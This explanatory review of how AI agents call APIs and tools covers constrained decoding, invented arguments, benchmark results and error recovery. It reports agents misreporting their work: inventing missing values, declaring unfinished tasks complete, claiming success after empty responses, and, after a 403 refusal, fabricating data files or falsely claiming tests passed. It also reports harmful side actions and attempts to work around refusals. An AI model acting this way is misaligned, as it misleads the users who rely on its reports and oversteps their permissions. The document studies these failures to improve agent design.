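Adding a sample input to each tool's description raised Mistral-Large's share of error-free runs on 134 FreshService requests from 11% to 76%. Invented arguments fell from 21% of cases to 1%. Part of this gain may come from the test itself, because the same method generated the sample inputs and the expected answers. In one task, the expected ticket status was the text `'302'`, and the number 302 counted as an error. A sample input shows the model that convention, which it could hardly have guessed. Still, real APIs also have arbitrary conventions, and an example is an easy way to convey them.

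### Blocking illegal tokens

A schema check catches an invented argument after the model has written it. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing it at all. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding adds a check before the choice:

1. The model computes the probability of each possible next token.
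2. A checker adds each candidate token to the text so far and tests whether the result could still become a legal call.
3. The software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from them.
5. The process repeats until the call is complete.

If token *j* has probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, and *m<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a legal token and 0 for an illegal one, its new probability is:

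```
new p_j = (m_j × p_j) / (sum of m_k × p_k over all tokens k)
```

Suppose the model is about to write the first argument for "Example Calendar", and each name is one token. The numbers are made up.

| Next token | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | 0.45 | 0 |
| `title` | 0.30 | 0 |
| `summary` | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| `timeZone` | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Without the check, the model would most likely have written `name`. The check makes `summary` the most likely choice, even though the model gave it only a 20% chance.

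Maninger and colleagues wrote software that translates an OpenAPI specification into such rules automatically. The rules are regular expressions, which are patterns that text must match. They narrow as the model writes. In the Axios code that their benchmark uses, the calendar request looks like this, with the server's name left out:

```
axios.post('/calendar/v3/calendars', {
  summary: 'Example Calendar',
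  timeZone: 'America/Los_Angeles'
});
```

- After `axios.`, the model can write only a method that the API uses.
- After `post(`, it can write only an address that has a POST endpoint. It could start on the invented address `/calendar/v3/createCalendar`, because `/calendar/v3/c` also begins the real one, but the checker blocks the `r` that comes next.
- After the address, it can write only that endpoint's arguments, each in the right part of the request and no more than once. It can't close the list until it has written all the required ones.
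- After an argument's name, it can write only a value of the right type. A number is illegal for `timeZone`, which takes text.

If the model starts with the wrong endpoint, such as the one that adds an existing calendar to the user's list, the rules restrict it to that endpoint's arguments, and the finished call is valid but does the wrong thing.

### What the rules achieved

Maninger and colleagues applied the rules to 23 open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the 395 artificial tasks of WAPIIBench. Illegal addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero for every model, as the design guarantees. The average share of fully correct calls rose from 13% to 28% when the model wrote the whole call, and from 26% to 57% when the prompt contained the endpoint.

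The researchers also report relative gains of 209% and 143%, but the weakest models probably inflate these figures, as they did for retrieval. The averages also aren't fully comparable, because they leave out any model that produced no working code. For whole calls, this excluded most of the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models until the rules forced them to use the right syntax.

The rules helped the strongest models enough to make up for a difference in quality. Code Llama 70B rose from 30% to 50% on whole calls, close to GPT-4o's 58%. With the endpoint supplied, it reached 72%, compared with GPT-4o's 59%. GPT-4o ran without the rules because the method needs the model's internal token probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide. Developers who use a closed model are limited to the constraints its provider offers. Ni and colleagues used one of these for their reference list, an OpenAI mode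 that forces output into the developer's schema.

Combining the rules with retrieved documentation produced the best individual scores, but the gains were less consistent. The table shows the average relative change in fully correct calls on the artificial tasks.

| Method | Model writes the whole call | Endpoint supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | +113% | −3% |
| Constrained decoding | +209% | +143% |
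| Both | +332% | +111% |

With both methods, DeepSeek-Coder 33B got 67% of calls entirely right, compared with 58% for GPT-4o without either. Retrieval helps the model find the right endpoint, and the rules prevent it from inventing one. But retrieval also makes the model more likely to add unneeded arguments, which the rules can't prevent because arguments such as Asana's `opt_pretty` are legal.

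On the 28 tasks from real code, constrained decoding alone raised correctness by a relative 69% for whole calls and 18% when the endpoint was supplied. However, it made six of the 23 models worse at whole calls, and adding retrieval raised that number to nine. The researchers recommend constrained decoding without reservation, but they recommend adding retrieval only after testing it with the particular model.

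The method also has drawbacks. Among models that could produce working code, the share of whole calls that ran fell from 92% to 81%. One possible reason is that blocking the most likely token can push a model into a sequence it would not otherwise generate, making the rest of its output less coherent. Generation with StarCoder2 also slowed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, but that was a prototype, and other implementations of constrained decoding add almost no delay.

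Coverage is a bigger problem for an agent that writes free-form code. These rules apply only to the standard form of an Axios call, so they wouldn't cover a request sent with another library. If the model passes a variable instead of a literal value, the checker can't determine what the variable will contain.

Strict rules also enforce any errors in the specification. GitLab's specification requires a number for the project ID, while the live server accepts text. A model bound by these rules could not write a text ID even if it knew the server would accept one. An outdated specification would likewise block any endpoint added since it was written. If the specification were only in the model's prompt, the model could at least try a different call after an error.

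### Legal calls with invented values

Many calls that obey the rules are still wrong. In the WAPIIBench tests with constrained decoding, 81% of whole calls ran but only 28% were correct, so about half of all calls were legal and ran but didn't match the reference answer. Some used the wrong endpoint or added an unneeded argument, and others had the wrong value. For example, a rule that `timeZone` must be text allows both `America/New_York` and `America/Los_Angeles`, whichever one the task requires.

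More recent models rarely break a schema, so most of their remaining errors are of this kind. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested nine open models that run on a single graphics card, including Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. The models had 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research, such as programs that classify scans. Of the 2,126 requests, 1,645 were complete, 307 asked for something no tool could do and 174 left out a required value. The researchers scored the first call each model wrote, without running it. They tested each model with and without reasoning, where a model writes out its thinking before it answers.

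They counted a value as invented if it wasn't in the request or the tool's schema, wasn't the expected answer, and couldn't be derived from the request by a fixed rule. The table shows three of the models. The fourth column gives ranges because a manual review of 200 flagged values found that the automatic check had flagged some of them wrongly.

| Model | Reasoning | Calls with a value that broke the schema | Calls with an invented value | Missing required value invented (of 174 requests) |
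|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | On | 0.2% | 17.3–17.9% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.4% | 16.8–23.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 0.1% | 10.0–10.3% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 0.1% | 7.4–10.4% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | On | 0% | 13.0–13.4% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 0.1% | 9.6–13.5% | 62% |

Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning broke the schema in only 4 of 1,747 calls, but in more than one in six it invented a value that no schema check would have caught.

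An invented value may be harmless. Most were settings the user hadn't mentioned, such as file paths or training options, and a sensible default may be what the user wanted. But the count misses some errors, because any value that appears somewhere in the request passes, even if the model put it in the wrong argument. The 17% figure therefore measures how often the model supplied a value that wasn't in the request, and the share of calls that would have done damage is unknown.

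The requests with a missing required value are more worrying, because the agent should ask for that value. The result agrees with the earlier experiment in the review by Albayaydh and colleagues, in which models also tended to make up missing information. Reasoning helped eight of the nine models, often a lot, but it made Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, somewhat worse.

Tzanis and Klontzas also report that the models handled at most 5.7% of these requests correctly. This figure is misleading because a response counted as correct only if the model called the right tool and left the missing argument empty. A model that asked the user for the value made no call, so it failed even though asking was the right thing to do.

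Strict rules could make this problem worse. Under the rules that Maninger and colleagues used, a model can't finish a call until it has written every required argument. If the user never gave the new calendar a name, the model still has to write a value for `summary`. A harness that enforces required arguments should also let the model stop and ask the user for missing information.

Tzanis and Klontzas propose a stricter design, in which the model never writes a value. Ordinary code extracts candidate values from the request and the schema and presents them as multiple-choice questions, with "not specified" among the options. A model trained to answer such questions picks an option. If a required value is missing, the software asks the user for it. The best agent of this kind correctly handled 93.9% of the complete requests and impossible requests combined, compared with 91.3% for the best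 ordinary agent.

None of the 10,888 calls from these agents contained an invented value. This is true almost by definition, because every option they were given counted as legitimate. The agents also correctly identified the missing value in 86% to 94% of the incomplete requests, which is a more informative result.

The design suits tools whose arguments are file paths, numbers and names. It can't write the text of an email or a description for an event, because there would be no candidate to choose. Even the calendar task needs a rule that converts "Los Angeles" into `America/Los_Angeles`. Each agent also made mistakes with real values, filling a missing required argument with another value from the request in two to six cases.

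## Completing tasks that take many calls

An agent that gets 95% of its API calls right will complete only about 60% of tasks that need ten calls, assuming no call affects another. Under that assumption, if each call succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* calls succeed is *p<sup>n</sup>*.

### How errors compound

Agents can repair some of their mistakes, which helps a great deal. If the agent repairs a fraction *r* of its failed calls, each step succeeds with this probability:

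```
p + (1 − p) × r
```

With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a ten-call task succeeds 90% of the time. But an agent can only repair the failures it notices. If half the failures are silent and the agent repairs 80% of the others, *r* drops to 0.4. The table shows the chance of completing a task when 95% of calls succeed at the first attempt.

| Calls in the task | No repairs | 40% of failures repaired | 80% of failures repaired |
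|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 54% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 22% | 61% |

Real calls do not fail independently, though. One misunderstanding can spoil every call in a task, and one wrong line in a specification can break every call to an API. When failures cluster like this, more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, every call fails in 5% of tasks and no call fails in the rest. The agent still gets 95% of its calls right, but it completes 95% of its tasks, however long they are.

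The formula also assumes that a task succeeds if every call succeeds and fails if any call fails. In practice, a failed search may not affect the result, and an agent can make ten correct calls but still fail the task because it stops before a necessary eleventh.

Longer tasks tend to be harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen instead of an API. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that should take a person well over two hours.

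### Checking what the agent leaves behind

Comparing each call with a reference answer doesn't work well for long tasks, because many sequences of calls can lead to the same result. Several benchmarks therefore let the agent choose its own calls, then check the data after it finishes.

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps with 457 APIs, where each "API" is a single operation. It has 750 tasks, and automated tests check the state of the apps at the end of each one. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) reproduces a prompt for AppWorld agents that sets out the order of work. Take a made-up request to pay back everyone who messaged the user about Saturday's dinner. An agent that follows the prompt would do roughly this:

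1. It reads the documentation of the messaging and payment apps before making any unfamiliar call.
2. It gets the user's credentials from a documented account API and logs in to each app separately.
3. It goes through every page of search results, and opens individual messages if the list leaves out details.
4. It works out what it owes each person from the data, without guessing, and removes duplicates.
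5. It makes the payments and, if an API allows it, checks that they went through.
6. It calls the endpoint that marks the task as complete, exactly once.

Most of these steps are about gathering the right information, and an agent could skip half of them without ever writing an invalid call.

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran several recent models on AppWorld's 585 test tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 91%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 88%, Kimi-K3 80% and Claude Opus 4.6 79%. Small models did much worse; Qwen3.5-9B completed 46%. But the researchers gave each agent a checked list of APIs for its task, so the agents didn't have to find the right ones among 457. An agent that starts from the documentation would probably score lower. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models than the ones tested.

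Inspecting the final state can also reveal changes that nobody asked for. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports these changes separately. WorkBench has 690 office tasks in a simulated workplace with a calendar, an inbox, a customer database, a project board and website statistics, and agents use 26 prepared tools. If a run fails, the benchmark records whether the agent also took a wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person. The last column in the table is calculated from the other two.

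| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a harmful side effect | Share of failures that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.2% | 12.8% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 15.1% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.3% | 38.7% | 56% |

In 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks and took harmful actions in 26%. Part of the improvement since then comes from corrections to the benchmark, which alone raised GPT-4's score by eight points. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Even so, harmful actions have dropped a lot.

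In Styles and Miller's results, Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks and did harm in about 13 of those 16. Its failures were much rarer than those of older models but no less harmful. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the strongest agents "now fail almost entirely in harmless ways".

### A task of 47 calls

The tasks in Toolathlon are longer and closer to real work. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark, which has 108 tasks built on 32 applications with 604 tools. Agents reach most of the tools through MCP. Some applications are live services such as Google Calendar, and others are real software that the researchers host and fill with realistic data. A separate script for each task checks the result.

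The requests are short and leave a lot unsaid. In one, the agent has to find the most accurate of ten saved versions of a model and upload it to Hugging Face, with a README page showing its scores on 15 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 made 47 calls:

1. It listed the folders and found the ten versions, along with some evaluation code, but no scores.
2. It searched for files with names containing "result", "log" or "accuracy", without success.
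3. It read the README, which had placeholders for the scores, and then the evaluation script. It concluded that it had to run the evaluation itself.
4. It ran the script on each version. Some benchmarks returned errors, because the researchers had planted simple mistakes in the code for the agent to fix.
5. It identified the right version and uploaded the files.
6. It left out the images that the README displays, so the task failed.

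The request hadn't mentioned the images, but the agent had read the README and could have worked out that the page needed them. The agent never tried to upload them, so no server would have returned an error.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, completing 38.6% of the tasks on average over three runs. GPT-5 completed 30.6%, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, completed 20.1%. Li and colleagues tested no model released after 2025, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do and are less useful than the paper's analysis of the failures.

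Li and colleagues counted calls to tools that don't exist and calls that returned an error. The strongest models rarely invented a tool's name. All models made calls that returned errors, but models with more of these errors did not complete significantly fewer tasks. The researchers suggest that an agent can learn how a tool works from error messages.

For most models, however, runs with call errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. The researchers take this as a sign that misunderstanding a tool hurts performance. But difficult tasks could also cause both more errors and more failures, in which case fixing the errors might not help much. Either way, the number of failed calls is a poor measure of how good an agent is.

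Task length didn't have the steady effect the formula predicts either. The researchers divided the tasks into three groups by the average number of turns agents took, where a turn is one round of the loop. The group with the fewest turns was generally the easiest, but the longest tasks were no harder than the middle group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 even did better on the longest. This comparison is flawed because an agent that gives up early also takes fewer turns, so some hard tasks may look short.

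Agents often gave up early. A user asked for an analysis of pop singles for each year of the 1940s. Grok Code Fast 1 finished 1940, declared the task complete after 66 turns and explained how to do the other nine years. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to copy tasks from a software project into Notion but added only 91 of the 116 rows.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from the group behind Gorilla, has 800 multi-turn tasks that run on simulated services. Li and colleagues count an average of only 3.8 turns per task, compared with 26.8 for Toolathlon. The leaderboard is an inexpensive and repeatable check of whether a model can write calls, but it provides little evidence of how well a model completes long tasks.

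### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because an agent's behavior varies between runs, a single success doesn't show that it is reliable. Researchers measure repeated attempts with pass@*k*, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k*, the share that it completes every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run.

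The gap between the two can be large, as these Toolathlon results show.

| Model | Average of three runs | At least one success (pass@3) | Three successes (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 30.6% | 43.5% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 20.1% | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 21.3% | 2.8% |

There must be some tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always completes and others that it nearly always fails. If it had a 38.6% chance on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only 6% of them and at least once in three runs on 77%, but the real figures are much closer together. It completed 31.5% of the tasks in some runs but not in others. A developer who tries one of these tasks once and sees it work could easily conclude that the agent can handle it.

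Pass@*k* is the right measure if a person can choose the best of several drafts. Pass^*k* is more relevant for an agent that writes to a live system without supervision, because failed attempts have already changed the data and another attempt may duplicate some of the changes.

Consistency seems to improve faster than peak ability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the root cause of a fault, with three attempts per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. The share solved in some attempts but not others changed more, falling from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. One agent using Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on the same cases, so a comparison based on a single run could easily have misidentified the better agent. These agents diagnose faults without changing anything, so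 the result may not apply to tasks that write data.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models each run 19 short office tasks ten times to find out where runs diverge. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

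Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. The score for tools depends on how many insertions, deletions or substitutions it takes to turn one sequence of tool names into the other. If one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another does the same after an extra search, the sequences differ by one step out of three, so the score is 0.67. This score averaged 0.87. The score for arguments is the number of values that two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. If two calls create the same event with different titles, and the other three arguments match, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. This score averaged 0.69, and fell to 0.52 when the request was deliberately vague.

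The models got 90% of runs right where the sequence of tools was stable and 61% where it was not. Variation in the arguments had no clear connection with success, though Yagubyan goes too far in calling it benign. Differences in search wording are harmless, but the grading checked only a few key arguments and would have missed many harmful differences in the others.

In 60% of cases where runs diverged, they did so within the first two calls. Yagubyan suggests comparing those calls with a known good run and flagging any differences. This could work for a routine job, but an agent reading a new API's documentation has no earlier run to compare with.

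### Errors in calls and errors in understanding

Recent agents usually fail because they misunderstand the request, stop too early or misuse the results, not because they write calls badly. The best evidence comes from *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), which sorted about 6,900 failures by cause.

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. In each task, the agent gets 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them. The benchmark doesn't inject failures, but live servers have rate limits and outages.

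In a sample task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of the company's most engaging campaign. The agent has to search for the paper, find the right database in Notion and query it, while ignoring nine irrelevant tools. Three campaigns tie for most engaging, so an answer that names only one is incomplete.

A language model grades the final answer against a list of facts, five in this case, and gives full, half or no credit for each. An answer needs 75% of the credit to pass. An agent that left out the localities could pass with 80%, although the user had asked for them. The grading also ignores any unwanted changes the agent made during the task.

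In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark passed 82.2% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 79.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 78.2% and GPT-5.5 75.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last of the 20 models with 40.2%. If a pass required 90% of the credit, Muse Spark would drop to 71.2% and GPT-5.5 to 56.4%. The test predates the current leading models.

The table shows the main cause of each failure, across all 20 models.

| Cause | Type | Share of failures |
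|---|---|---|
| Stopped before finishing | Understanding | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | Understanding | 15.1% |
| Combined correct results wrongly | Understanding | 12.0% |
| Used no tool when one was necessary | Call | 10.5% |
| Could not recover from an error | Call | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | Call | 9.0% |
| Misread a tool's output | Understanding | 7.6% |
| Wrote a call with missing or wrong arguments | Call | 6.9% |
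| Invented a fact, reasoned badly or ignored a condition | Understanding | 9.9% |

In total, 63.3% of the failures were errors of understanding and 36.7% were errors in using tools. In many of the tool-use failures, the agent never wrote a faulty call. Bad arguments were the main cause of failure in only about 2.5% of all tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.9% for GPT-5.5.

Newer models have mostly stopped quitting early. GPT-5.4 quit early in about 12% of all tasks, but GPT-5.5 in only 1%. GPT-5.5's overall score was just five points higher, though, because other errors became more common. For example, it combined correct results wrongly in about 5% of tasks, up from 3%. Presumably, GPT-5.5 finished some of the tasks that GPT-5.4 abandoned but got them wrong.

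A language model also assigned the causes, and some of them are hard to tell apart. If an agent searches the wrong month, for example, it may have misread the request or written a bad argument. But other benchmarks support the same conclusion. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), agents have to find the right tools among 511. GPT-5.4 called 83% of the tools it was expected to use and Kimi 2.6 called 73%, yet both passed 41.5% of the tasks. *ToolFailBench* (2026) finds that models with similar scores can fail in different ways, with some skipping a tool they need and others calling it and then ignoring the result.

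The remaining errors in WorkBench are also of this kind. According to Styles and Miller, format errors have disappeared, partly because of constrained decoding. But one model booked a meeting about a colleague's overdue tasks when the tasks were only due that day. Agents also sometimes treated five search results as the complete list, although the search tool's description stated that it returns at most five.

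All these agents used prepared tools, so bad calls may cause a larger share of failures for agents that work from documentation. In *Agent-Diff*, where agents write their own requests, documentation raised the overall pass rate, but it helped more with simple tasks than with complex ones. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to build a Box hub with the wrong endpoints and received empty responses, but reported success. It used the right endpoints and completed the task when it had the documentation.

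Correct documentation can also lead an agent to a bad plan. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an agent that had to order a laptop with certain software through ServiceNow, a platform for internal company services. Without documentation, the agent explored the API, found an endpoint that orders an item directly and finished in 7 calls. With documentation, it made 19 calls. It used 12 of them to search the documentation, then followed the documented procedure of adding the laptop to a cart and checking out. The software options needed a separate call that the documentation didn't explain clearly, so the agent ordered the laptop without them.

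## How agents respond when a call fails

In MCP-Atlas, about a tenth of the failed tasks failed mainly because the agent could not recover from an error. Recovery is difficult partly because errors that look alike need different responses. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, give three examples:

- A request for data returns a 503 error. The service is temporarily down, so the agent should repeat the call.
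- A call that edits a file fails because a required field, `old_string`, is empty. The agent should fill in the field and call again.
- A data service returns a 403 error because the request needs an access token that the agent doesn't have. The agent should stop and tell the user.

A 503 error usually means the service is temporarily unavailable, so an agent that gives up abandons a task that might have worked a few seconds later. Retrying after a 403, which means the server has refused the request, wastes calls. The agent may also look for a way around the refusal, sometimes a destructive one. Even a justified retry can duplicate the action if the call isn't idempotent.

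### How the error reaches the model

The harness puts the error in the conversation where a successful result would have gone, so the model mostly has to work out from the wording what went wrong. MCP adds a flag called `isError`. If an agent tried to create a calendar without a name, an MCP server might return this:

```
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "isError": true,
  "content": [
    {"type": "text", "text": "summary must not be empty"}
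  ]
}
```

MCP reports some failures as protocol errors with a numeric code. The code −32602, for example, can mean that the tool doesn't exist or that an argument is wrong.

*Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examines how much ordinary software can learn about a failed call without interpreting the text of the response. Mehan caused 21 failures on ten MCP servers, mostly by calling tools that don't exist or sending invalid arguments. An error flag or code identified 18 of them as failures. The other three looked like successes, and only the text mentioned a problem. The machine-readable fields never gave a specific cause or a repair, while the text gave a cause in 19 cases.

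None of the results Mehan collected stated how long to wait or whether it was safe to repeat the call. This finding is limited because he avoided overloading the servers and so collected no timeouts or rate-limit errors, for which that information matters most. For the failures he did collect, a harness could usually detect that something had gone wrong, but the model or some other reader of the text had to choose a response.

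Some harnesses do more than pass the error to the model. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that gives the model guidance and lets it retry a failed tool up to three times. LangChain, another framework for building agents, has a component that retries calls, and Claude Code lets developers add their own text after a failure. Woo and colleagues surveyed these features in October 2026 and found no controlled test of any of them.

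### The same error in a different place

Woo and colleagues tested whether a model's response depends on where the error appears in the conversation. Across two studies, they used 13 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The first study used 60 invented scenarios with tools that only read data, such as flight status and parcel tracking. Each scenario came with a temporary, a correctable and a permanent error. In the unchanged condition, the error stayed in the tool's result. In another condition, the software removed the failed call from the conversation and added a note to the user's message. The note described the call and the error, with a sentence of guidance on whether to retry, correct the call or stop.

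The table shows how often six models chose the right next action, first with the error unchanged and then with the note and guidance.

| Model | Temporary error: repeated the call | Correctable error: corrected the call | Permanent error: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% → 100% | 48% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 100% | 98% → 100% | 2% → 0% |
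| Gemma 4 12B | 12% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% → 100% | 13% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% → 100% | 38% → 98% | 100% → 100% |

When the error was left in the tool's result, five of the six models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary errors. Their perfect scores on permanent errors are therefore less impressive than they look. Qwen3-8B seems to have stopped, and Llama-3.1-8B to have repeated the call, almost regardless of the error.

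The guidance told the models the right action, so the improved scores measure whether a model follows guidance, not whether it can diagnose an error. Its position also mattered. When the same sentence came at the end of the tool's result, Qwen3-8B repeated the call after only 8% of temporary errors. The note without guidance also made most models retry, but with that note Qwen2.5-7B stopped after only 30% of permanent errors, down from 100%.

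Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after permanent errors, whatever the note contained. Even when the note included the sentence "Do not call any tool again", the model stopped in 0 of 60 cases. Keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding a new user message after it made the model stop in 59 of 60 cases.

The second study tested this remedy with new scenarios. It compared five ways of delivering an error:

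- Leave the conversation unchanged.
- Add the guidance to the tool's result.
- Remove the failed call, and add the note and guidance to the earlier user message.
- Keep the failed call, and put the note and guidance in a new user message after it.
- Remove the failed call, and put the note and guidance in a new user message.

Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors when the conversation was unchanged, but after only 2% when a note replaced the failed call. It stopped after 100% when the call stayed and the note followed in a new message, so removing the call had caused the drop. For the other models, the two kinds of note did about equally well on average, though Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new message.

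The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. Two Qwen3.6 models chose the right action in only 21% and 23% of cases with no change to the conversation, and in 56% and 58% with the failed call kept and a new message added. These scores are much lower than in the invented scenarios, presumably because a long coding session offers many other things to do next.

### When the software has to guess the kind of error

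In those studies, the type of error was available to the software describing it. Woo and colleagues then built the method into an inference engine, the program that runs a model, and gave it fixed rules for recognizing errors from flags and wording. They tested it on two benchmarks that plant failures in otherwise working tools: ToolMaze (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, *When Tools Fail*, 2026) and Loud/Quiet (Kraishan, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 2026).

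On ToolMaze, the method raised the pass rate for visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two larger models. Almost all of the small models' improvement came on temporary errors, where their pass rate rose from 3% to 28%.

The rules gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's error messages. They gave the wrong guidance for 4%, treating permanent errors as temporary, and none for the rest. A version that was given the exact kind of each error scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put the guidance in the tool's result, where it had been less effective. A harness with information about what its own tools did could therefore probably help more than better placement of the guidance would.

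The method made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet. That benchmark scores the final state of a task with several user requests, so a better response to one error may not change the score. The rules also gave no guidance when a tool had disappeared, because they classified that error as ambiguous.

### Made-up results after a refusal

Woo and colleagues also tried the method with Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on six small projects. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. In one condition, the service always returned a 403 error with a message that the request needed a token. The agent never received any data, so it could only produce a result file by making up the data.

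Without the method, the agent ran six times with Qwen3-8B and six times with Qwen3-32B, and it wrote a result file in 5 of the 12 runs. It also kept requesting the data, averaging 7.7 requests per run with the smaller model and 3.8 with the larger. In all 12 runs with the method's note and guidance, the agent made one request, reported the access problem and wrote no file.

Agents sometimes behaved badly even when they appeared to report the problem to the user. Without the method, an automatic keyword search counted seven runs in which the agent reported the problem. When the researchers read the messages, they found that in one run the agent claimed the tests had passed after it added an authorization header. In two others, the agent reported the error but left a made-up file behind.

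The result shows that an agent can respond to a clearly worded refusal by producing false data, which is worse than leaving the task unfinished because someone may use the file. Twelve runs with one agent can't show how common this is, and the models are much weaker than current frontier models.

The same method was less reliable for temporary errors. When the service failed twice and then worked, Qwen3-32B passed the tests in three runs without the method and in all six with it, but Qwen3-8B passed in three without it and two with it.

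### Repeating a call that just failed

Showing a model its failed call and the resulting error message can make it more likely to repeat the call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found this in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Before the failure, the models gave the failed call an average probability of 6% among four candidate calls. Once the conversation contained the call and its error message, the probability rose to 54%.

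The failed calls contained typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format, so repeating them was never the right response. Gumaan measured the effect of the error record as follows:

```
gain = log P(failed call, before the record)
       − log P(failed call, after the record)
```

A positive gain means that the record makes the model less likely to repeat the failed call. The average gain was negative for every model, at about −1 per token, so the record made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as probable.

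To find out why models repeat failed calls, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without mentioning success or failure. Most of the effect remained. He attributes 83% of it to the text of the call being in the conversation, where the model can copy it. Rewriting the error message made little difference, even when the new version named the correct argument. Error messages that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely because they gave the model a second copy.

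Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks with different ways of recording a failure.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one exactly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and its error | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
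| Keeps everything, but blocks the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt was worst because it put the model back in the situation where it had made the mistake. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it wrote the same call again. Deletion would probably do less harm if the choice of token were somewhat random. Blocking repeated calls stopped most of the loops, but the model completed no additional tasks because it still had to find a call that worked.

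These results seem to contradict common advice to leave failures in the conversation. Woo and colleagues cite a 2025 blog post in which Yichao Ji of Manus, a company that builds agents, argues that a model needs to see the evidence of a failure to avoid repeating it. Their own data support Ji's argument for larger models. They calculated the same gain for most of their 13 models, and it averaged 0.45 per token for the smaller group and 0.52 for the larger. The record made a repeat more likely in only about 12% of cases.

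Model size is the obvious explanation for the two studies' different results, though their tasks and errors also differed. In Gumaan's study, larger models copied less. A line through his six results would reach zero gain somewhere between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which model he left out, and he warns against relying on it. Data from Woo and colleagues suggest that the gain disappears at a much smaller model size.

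After a 503 error, repeating the call is the right response, but most of the models that Woo and colleagues tested did it too rarely. Blocking every repeated call would make this worse, so a harness should block repeats only after errors that a retry can't fix.

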